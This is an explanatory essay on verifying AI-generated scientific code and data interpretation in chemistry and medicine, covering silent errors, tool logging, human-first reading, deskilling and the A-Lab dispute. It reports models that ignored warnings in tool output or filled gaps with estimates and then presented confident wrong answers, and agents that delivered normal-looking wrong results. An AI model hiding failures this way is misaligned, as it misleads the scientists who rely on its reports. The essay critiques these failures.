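In *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025) had five open models write programs to analyse and plot 12 simple tables, 61 NASA satellite datasets and 11 sets of medical MRI scans. They sorted the programs into those that ran and gave the right output, those that ran and gave wrong or incomplete output, and those that failed to run. Devstral-24B did best on the NASA data. About 30% of its programs were correct when the prompt spelled out the technical details, and 21% were correct with simpler prompts, like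 those a scientist with little programming experience might write.

The researchers then added three strategies to the simple prompts, one on top of another.

| Strategy | What the model receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the data | The exact location of each relevant variable in the file | More programs ran with all five models, but only slightly more were correct |
| Retrieved examples | Explained snippets of code for similar tasks | Many more correct results for Devstral on MRI scans, no significant gain on NASA data, and a decline for Magicoder-7B on NASA data |
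| Error repair (Devstral only) | The error message from the failed run, for up to six rounds | Steady gains on NASA data, gains mostly in the first round on simple tables, little or none on MRI scans |

The error-repair loop ends as soon as a program runs without an error message, even if the output is wrong. Chakroborti and colleagues consider a wrong output an improvement on a crash because it is generally easier to fix. That may be true of a plot that is obviously blank or upside down. But when nobody knows the correct number in advance, a crash is safer because the scientist at least learns that something went wrong.

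Better models can still get the science wrong in code that runs, and such errors may make up a larger share of those that remain. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), models wrote programs for problems in quantum computing and revised them after each failed run. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. Weaker models mainly failed to produce code that ran, while stronger ones mainly struggled to get the science right.

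Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, counted these silent errors in 580 data analyses where an AI agent called DS-STAR had scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking result with no sign of trouble. One task was to put two top-five rankings side by side, but the program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

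Their own system requires the agent to declare each operation's inputs and settings, then checks them against what the system has recorded about the data. It rejects a merge of two lists if the agent has not stated how to pair the entries. It also rejects a search for "United States" in a column if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". If the agent has seen only the first few rows, the system allows the search, because the value might appear further down.

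Over the same 1,054 tasks, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a merge has no pairing rule, but it can't easily detect that the scientist meant a different set of measurements. For example, an NMR script that integrates the wrong region of the spectrum would still run without an error message.

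The inputs need inspection as well as the code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that read measurements off a published figure. It captured some of the trends but left out some points and made up others. Even a correct calculation on those numbers could still have given a wrong result. Plotting the extracted points over the original figure is a quick way to find such errors.

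### Restricting the model to logged tools

Inspecting code is a safeguard only if someone is able to do it. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) argues that checking a 40-line analysis script takes the same expertise that the user lacks. It proposes giving the model a fixed set of ready-made tools instead, so that it cannot call a function that does not exist, although it can still choose the wrong strategy.

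van Tilborg and Grisoni (2026), in *ChemLint*, built a system of this kind for cleaning and modelling datasets of molecules. The user talks to an ordinary model such as Claude or ChatGPT, which plans the work and explains the results. About 150 tools carry out the operations, each of which does one well-defined job, such as removing salts or finding duplicates, and gives the same output every time for the same input. Whenever a tool changes a dataset, ChemLint saves a new file, keeps the old one, and logs the tool, its settings, the time and a short explanation from the model.

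As a test, the researchers asked a model to build a predictor of whether drugs can pass from the blood into the brain. They then gave a fresh session only the log and asked it to repeat the work. It ran the same steps in the same order and got the same performance on the test molecules. The model also wrote a methods section from the log. The researchers checked every recorded step in it and found the section accurate.

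But a result can be repeatable and still depend heavily on one choice. This predictor scored 0.93 on molecules whose core structures did not appear in the training data, on the usual scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Elsewhere in the paper, a predictor of the same type scored only 0.67 on the same collection, using a ready-made split that also kept the core structures apart. A reader can investigate the difference because the log shows which molecules went into each part of the split, but a chemist cannot learn from it which score to expect on new compounds. Van Tilborg and Grisoni say that the system does not yet match its tests to the intended use.

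They also report that the model treated zwitterions, molecules with both a positive and a negative charge, differently from one prompt to another. ChemLint makes such a decision visible but leaves it to the model or the user. It works on molecular structures, not spectra, so a chemist with an NMR problem would need similar tools for correcting baselines, picking peaks and measuring areas.

### A check that anyone can repeat

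Christmann (2024), in *What I Learned from Analyzing Accurate Mass Data*, used language models to help write a program that checks chemists' work without itself using a model. Christmann, a chemistry professor who had never programmed in Python, took a four-hour tutorial and then built the program using code from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and existing software for calculating masses.

The program checks accurate mass measurements, which chemists use to confirm a molecule's formula. A mass spectrometer weighs the molecule as a charged ion, often with a sodium atom attached, and the chemist reports the formula of the ion, its calculated mass and the mass found. In an example from a style guide, the ion is C13H17NO3Na⁺, the calculated mass is 258.1101 and the mass found is 258.1074. The difference in parts per million is

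(258.1074 − 258.1101) / 258.1101 × 1,000,000 = −10.5.

This is just outside the limit of 10 that Christmann chose. The program also recalculates the mass from the formula. Adding up the atoms gives 258.1106, and subtracting 0.0005 for the electron that the ion has lost gives 258.1101, so the reported calculation is right. If the chemist had forgotten the electron, the reported and recalculated masses would have differed by about 2 parts per million.

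Christmann ran the program on the supporting information of 3,028 papers published in *Organic Letters* in 2023 and 2024. These files contained about 102,000 accurate mass measurements.

| Problem | Measurements affected |
|---|---|
| Mass of the electron ignored | 20,256 |
| Hydrogen atom missing from the ion's formula | 2,979 |
| Sodium atom missing from the ion's formula | 1,072 |
| Rounded mass used for the added hydrogen or sodium | 238 |
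| Average molecular weight used instead of exact mass | 42 |
| Typing errors, including swapped digits | 115 |

Even if the electron's mass is ignored, only about 40% of the files with such data were free of errors. Most of the errors were harmless departures from the journal's conventions. Christmann considers 280 of them serious, namely the rounded masses and the molecular weights, because they often came from misunderstanding how to calculate an exact mass.

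In some of these cases, the measured mass agreed with the wrong calculation. This can happen by chance, because exact mass and molecular weight are nearly equal for a few formulas. But a real measurement would not normally match a miscalculated mass. In analytica-world's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications*, Christmann says the matches raise the question of whether some measurements were fabricated.

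Christmann's program gives the same answer each time, and a reader can check any result with a table of atomic masses and a calculator. If a chemist instead asked a chatbot whether a mass matched a formula, the reply might be correct, but it could change with the wording or from one run to the next, and the chemist would have to do the calculation anyway to check it. The models' mistakes could still have ended up in the program's code. Christmann tested it on a made-up file containing each common type of error, and a test like that only has to succeed once for each version of the program.

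The program checks only whether the formula and the masses agree. It cannot check whether the formula fits the structure. Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate, for example, both have a calculated mass of 111.0417 with sodium attached, so a chemist who confused the two could report the wrong ester with an accurate mass that matched perfectly.

### Letting an experiment decide

Some claims can't be settled by any available calculation or record. In one test by Liu and colleagues, GLM-5.3 raised the possibility that an additive might poison a reaction's palladium catalyst, but dismissed it as "speculative" and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. For reactions that had yielded less than 20%, only one of 140 predictions by the 14 models came within ten percentage points of the measured yield. A chemist could easily have made the same mistake as GLM-5.3, and running the reaction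 would have revealed it.

Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, used experiments to compare a chemist's synthesis recipes with a language model's. The targets were metal oxides from one family of layered crystals, some known and others never reported. For each target, the chemist and the model wrote separate recipes, and researchers followed each recipe twice. They identified the products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks characteristic of each crystal. If both recipes failed, the chemist and the model were given the results and wrote new recipes.

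The number in brackets is the uncertainty, so 83(8)% means 83% give or take 8 points.

| Targets | Chemist's recipes | Model's recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Known compounds, round one | 83(8)% | 75(9)% |
| Unreported compounds, round one | 17(9)% | 22(10)% |
| Known compounds, round two | 79(8)% | 71(9)% |
| Unreported compounds, round two | 22(7)% | 14(6)% |

In round one, the chemist's recipes worked for ten of the twelve known compounds and the model's for nine. The difference was LaNiO3, which needs more oxygen than the model's recipe supplied. The chemist made it with a recently developed molten-salt method. Bassen and colleagues say that the chemist did better at finding new materials in round two, but the 8-point gap is within the combined uncertainty of about 9 points.

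The criterion for success was loose. A recipe for a known compound succeeded if diffraction detected any of the target, even if most of the product was something else, as happened with La3Ni2O7. A recipe for an unreported compound succeeded if it gave evidence of any new material, even if it wasn't the intended one. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a recipe would give a pure product. The study also compares the model with only one chemist, Bassen, who wrote all the human recipes and helped to judge the results by analysing the diffraction data.

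Experiments can also disagree with each other, so a single run can look conclusive when it is not. The same human recipe for Ba2CeO4 succeeded in one run and failed in the other. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest small differences in furnace temperature, humidity or starting materials as possible causes.

The study's main discovery, the material Ba3PtO5, was accidental. The chemist had written a recipe for growing crystals of a terbium compound in a platinum crucible, but the barium carbonate reacted with the crucible instead.

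The study tests recipes, not the interpretation of data. The model proposed what to do in the laboratory, and people read the diffraction patterns. The study therefore shows how an experiment can settle a disagreement between a chemist and a model, but not how well either would have interpreted the results.

A quick experiment can test the two readings of the C4H8O2 sample. The chemist adds a drop of pure ethyl acetate to the tube and records the spectrum again. If the sample is ethyl acetate, the three existing signals grow. If it is methyl propanoate, a second quartet, singlet and triplet appear in new places. The result does not depend on the chemist's confidence or the model's argument.

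### When the check is right and the conclusion is wrong

A calculation can finish without errors and still be wrong for the problem. *CheMatAgent* (2025), which describes a system with 137 chemistry and materials tools, reports that agents struggle to pick the right tool and to fill in its settings. In one task set by Liu and colleagues, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had to calculate the energy barrier of a reaction involving a negative ion. It chose a respected method but left out the mathematical functions needed to describe the ion's loosely held electrons. All six calculations finished normally, but the barrier was wrong. Testing the same settings first on a similar reaction with a known barrier would probably have revealed the problem.

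The model can also get a valid result and then misuse it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran a tool whose output showed that its leading candidate structure had the wrong molecular formula. It still ranked that structure first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the right formula second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had four of eight planned calculations rejected because they would have taken too long. It wrote that the other four were not enough, filled the gap with an estimate, and submitted an energy twice the reference value. In both cases the warning was in the tool's output, so a chemist who read only the final answer would have missed it.

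More capable models seem to make subtler mistakes of this kind. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were less likely than other models to choose or apply the wrong method, but more likely to misdescribe how the variables were related once they had the results.

Finally, every check can be correct but apply to the wrong sample. Suppose the chemist who heated propanoic acid with methanol accepts the model's correction and concludes that the compound in the tube is ethyl acetate. The shifts match the reference table, the accurate mass fits the formula, and adding pure ethyl acetate makes the existing signals grow. None of these checks shows that the reaction failed to give methyl propanoate, because the ethyl acetate is solvent left over from purification and the product may still be in the flask. To find out, the chemist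 has to measure a new sample from the flask.

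## When the first reader or the reference data fall short

Human-first interpretation assumes that the scientist can interpret the data competently, has time to do so, and can eventually find out which interpretation was right when theirs differs from the model's. Each assumption fails in some cases. Some automated systems now interpret certain spectra about as well as specialists, some laboratories produce samples faster than anyone can interpret them, and a compound that nobody has made before has no reference spectrum.

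### Machines that match or beat the first reader

*End-to-end multimodal structure elucidation from raw spectra* (Mirza, Patiny and Jablonka, 2026) describes SECS, a system that proposes structures from unprocessed spectra. Its neural networks convert spectra and molecules into lists of numbers, and training makes the list for a molecule similar to the lists for its own spectra. Given a new spectrum, SECS first finds the closest matches among known molecules of similar composition. An evolutionary algorithm then adds, removes and swaps atoms and bonds, keeping the changes that improve the match. The chemist gets a ranked list of candidates with scores. SECS is not a general chat model and cannot explain its answer in words.

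The developers compared SECS with people on 20 molecules, chosen at random from recently published compounds with up to 15 heavy atoms. Participants had to work out each structure from its proton NMR spectrum. According to *Teaching a machine to read raw spectroscopic data*, an account by one of the developers, three PhD students with chemistry backgrounds and three NMR experts took part. SECS performed competitively and beat one of the experts.

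Twenty molecules are too few to rank the system against individual chemists. The system's first choice was right for 28% of the 323 molecules in the group from which the 20 came, so a chemist who matched it would also be wrong about most of them. At that rate, the system would identify five or six of 20, and chance could easily change the count by two in either direction.

The task was unusually hard because it left out the carbon spectrum, which a chemist with an unknown sample would normally want. On a separate set of 34 molecules, adding carbon data raised the system's accuracy from 56% to 88%. In *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes*, Körner quotes the developers calling the comparison a pilot study and SECS a useful "second opinion", not a replacement for expertise.

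A medical study found a much wider gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses questions and tests one step at a time and revises its hypotheses as answers arrive. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them.

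In the simulated cases in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the physician or system starts with a summary of two or three sentences and has to request everything else from a language model with access to the case file. If the published case lacks a requested test, that model makes up a plausible result. Another language model grades the final diagnosis.

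These were exceptionally puzzling cases, and each physician worked alone, whereas a chemist can take a hard spectrum to a spectroscopist. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not include specialist teams or measure how real patients fared.

The gap still matters when deciding whose answer to keep. If the physician's and the system's errors on the hard cases were independent, the system would be right in about nine out of ten disagreements where one of them was right. A physician who usually stuck with their first diagnosis would then reject a lot of correct advice.

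### Is a weak first reading worth having?

If the scientist is much less accurate than the model, most disagreements will come from mistakes in the scientist's first reading, and each takes time to check. The result can also be worse than using the model alone, as the earlier calculation for weak readers and a strong model showed.

A weak first reading adds noise to the result only if it influences the decision. A laboratory could have a new student interpret every spectrum first, but keep the model's answer unless a measurement or a reference value contradicts it. The student's reading would take time and could not overrule the model by itself, so whether it is worthwhile would depend on its other benefits.

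Writing down a guess before seeing the model's answer may improve accountability. Somebody has to answer for a published structure, and by Auslander's rule, researchers who cannot evaluate a model's output have handed over the decision. A chemist who tries to assign the signals first can find out that they need a colleague's help, which a fluent explanation from the model could otherwise hide. Guessing first does not, however, make the chemist competent to evaluate the answer.

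The chemist also knows things that may not be in the prompt, such as which solvents were on the bench or whether a flask was left open overnight. This knowledge is a good reason to involve the chemist but a weaker reason to have the chemist interpret the spectrum first, because most of it could be stated in the prompt. Context can also mislead, as the planned reaction misled the chemist who expected methyl propanoate.

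Of the benefits of human-first interpretation, practice depends most on chemists reading the spectra themselves. If they stop, they may lose the ability to check the model, and newcomers may never acquire it.

### Evidence that assistance erodes skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues asked whether doctors who had started using such software became worse at finding growths without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes the study in detail.

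The researchers looked back at records from four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

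| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI was introduced | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups of examinations.

The study cannot establish that AI caused the drop, because it did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would grow, level off or reverse. The review's search found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

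Doctors who use AI can get worse at working without it and still perform better when they have it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another 2026 review, reports that randomised trials consistently found higher detection rates with AI, especially for very small growths. It is still unclear whether finding more of these small growths prevents deaths from cancer. Lost skill matters most when the software is unavailable or wrong, and a scientist reviewing a model's answer always has to be ready for it to be wrong.

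The software in the study marked growths while the doctors were looking, which is closer to model-first than to human-first, and the study did not compare different orders of work. Interpreting the data first would at least keep chemists practising, but the Polish results do not show whether that is enough to preserve their skill. Spotting a growth in moving video is different from reasoning through a peak list, so chemists might not lose the same six points. A laboratory could test whether its chemists are losing skill by giving them a few spectra of known compounds every few months to interpret without the model.

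### When there are too many samples

Even an excellent spectroscopist can't read everything that an automated laboratory produces. *NMRTrans* (2026), which presents another system for reading NMR spectra, notes that manual interpretation has not kept pace with high-throughput chemistry. Mirza and colleagues cite blind studies in which peak picking took an average of 84 minutes per dataset. At that speed, a laboratory producing 21 datasets a day would need more than 29 hours of peak picking daily, plus the time to propose structures. Simple spectra take far less time, but automated laboratories can produce far more than 21 datasets a day.

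Such a laboratory can still use human-first reading for some of its samples. Suppose it records 1,000 spectra a week, the model misreads 100 of them, and the chemists have time to read 50. Suppose also that the model marks 200 of its answers as uncertain, including 70 of the 100 errors. The table assumes that the chemists are always right. All the numbers are invented.

| How the laboratory chooses 50 spectra | Expected model errors among them | Main weakness |
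|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 5 | Leaves 95 errors in place |
| At random from the 200 uncertain answers | 17 or 18 | Cannot find the 30 confident errors |
| The 50 with the highest stakes | 5, if stakes are unrelated to difficulty | Gives no error rate for the other samples |

Reviewers find the most errors per hour by reading the cases the machine is least certain about. Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that the group behind the A-Lab, an automated laboratory, now sends ambiguous results to a human expert. This approach is only as good as the machine's measure of its own uncertainty. For SECS, a scaled score above 0.94 means the answer has about a 94% chance of being right. That holds only for samples like those used to calibrate the score, so an unfamiliar kind of compound could get a high score and a wrong structure.

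A random sample finds fewer errors, but it is the only one of these options that estimates how often the model is wrong overall. The estimate is rough at first. Five errors in 50 readings suggest an error rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. After ten weeks at the same rate, with 50 errors in 500 readings, the interval would narrow to roughly 7.5% to 13%. A rise in the error rate could mean that the laboratory's samples or model had changed.

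High-stakes samples deserve a human reading even when the model's confidence is high, because a wrong structure does much more harm if someone will give the compound to an animal or if a year of synthesis depends on it. A sensible plan for most automated laboratories would be to read all of these samples, spend most of the remaining time on uncertain cases, and read a small random selection of the rest.

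The chemist should still record a reading before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise the random sample may measure how often the model persuades the chemist rather than how often it is right. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft is planning something similar with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of patients with physicians' independent evaluations.

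### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds, then identifies the products by X-ray diffraction. Machine-learning software trained for the purpose interpreted the diffraction patterns, so the dispute is not direct evidence about language models, but it shows what can happen when no human reads the data first and no reference sample exists.

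In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full critique, which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Chemistry World (2024) describes their two main objections.

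The first concerned disorder. In a disordered crystal containing two metals, the metals share the same positions more or less at random, whereas in an ordered one each metal has its own fixed positions. The A-Lab's predicted structures were all ordered because those are much easier to calculate. According to Palgrave, two-thirds of the predictions were merely ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

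Diffraction may not easily distinguish the two versions. Ordering can add peaks to the pattern, but they are often weak, especially if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons. A measured pattern can therefore fit the new, ordered structure quite well even when the powder is the old, disordered one. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's supposedly different products had identical patterns.

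The other objection was to the automated Rietveld refinement. In this technique, a researcher or a program calculates the diffraction pattern for a proposed structure, then adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Palgrave called the A-Lab's refinements "completely novice human level" and said they had led to some misidentified products.

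Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. He published more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In their *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty, and explain that they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now ends in "synthesis of inorganic materials". The researchers also removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. They re-analysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36, and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone.

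The critics were therefore largely right about novelty, but the correction supports most of the A-Lab's identifications. Dairaghi describes the outcome as a 12% misattribution rate, which matches five of the original 41 compounds. That description is a little harsh, because an inconclusive pattern does not prove that the compound was absent.

The re-analysis was also not blind, because the people who did it already knew the platform's answers and had publicly defended them, although outside reviewers assessed the work. In a stronger test, crystallographers would have worked from the patterns and the starting ingredients without knowing which compound the A-Lab was trying to make.

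Lack of time is a poor excuse here, because only 41 patterns supported the A-Lab's claim of discovery, and a crystallographer could have read them all before publication. Nobody could expect a person to approve each of the robot's 21 experiments a day while it was running, but the patterns behind the claim were obviously high-stakes. Palgrave saw serious problems soon after publication.

### Why new compounds are the hardest case

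A chemist can settle a disagreement about a known compound by looking up a reference spectrum or measuring a pure sample, but neither exists for a new compound. The chemist and the model then both have to reason from similar compounds, and they will often choose the same ones. If the new compound behaves unusually, both may make the same mistake.

Calculated reference data can fill the gap, but they depend on the assumptions behind the calculation. A pattern calculated from an ordered structure will be that of an ordered crystal, whether a person or a language model compares it with the measurement. The Stack (2024) reports a similar criticism of GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California found that many entries assumed an unrealistic ordering of metal ions. A chemist who treats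 such a list as a catalogue of known compounds could easily be checking one prediction against another.

It is also hard to know how much to trust either reader. A laboratory can measure a chemist's or a model's accuracy only on samples whose identity it already knows, and these are usually familiar compounds. The results for SECS suggest how much accuracy can drop on compounds outside the test set. Its first choice was right 82% of the time on simulated spectra, using four kinds of data. On the recently published compounds, it was right 28% of the time for small molecules and 10% for the full set of 1,486, which included larger ones. Some of that drop comes from having less data and messier spectra, so it doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone.

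Mirza and colleagues examined four natural compounds whose first published structures were wrong. At least two of the original teams had used four analytical techniques. Other chemists eventually disproved two of the four structures by synthesising compounds.

SECS gave all four wrong structures low scores and proposed the correct ones. However, the researchers had simulated the spectra from the structures that chemists now accept. The original teams had only measured spectra and could not have known that their structures were wrong.

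The human-first note can still help with a new compound if it lists the ordinary explanations that the chemist has not ruled out. For an A-Lab powder, the most useful entry would have been "possibly the known compound, with the two metals sharing sites". A crystallographer could then have looked for the weak extra peaks that ordered metals should produce, or used another technique if the metals were too similar for X-rays to distinguish. If the evidence still fitted both structures, the note should have recorded the compound's identity as unresolved, even if the chemist and the model had both chosen the new structure.
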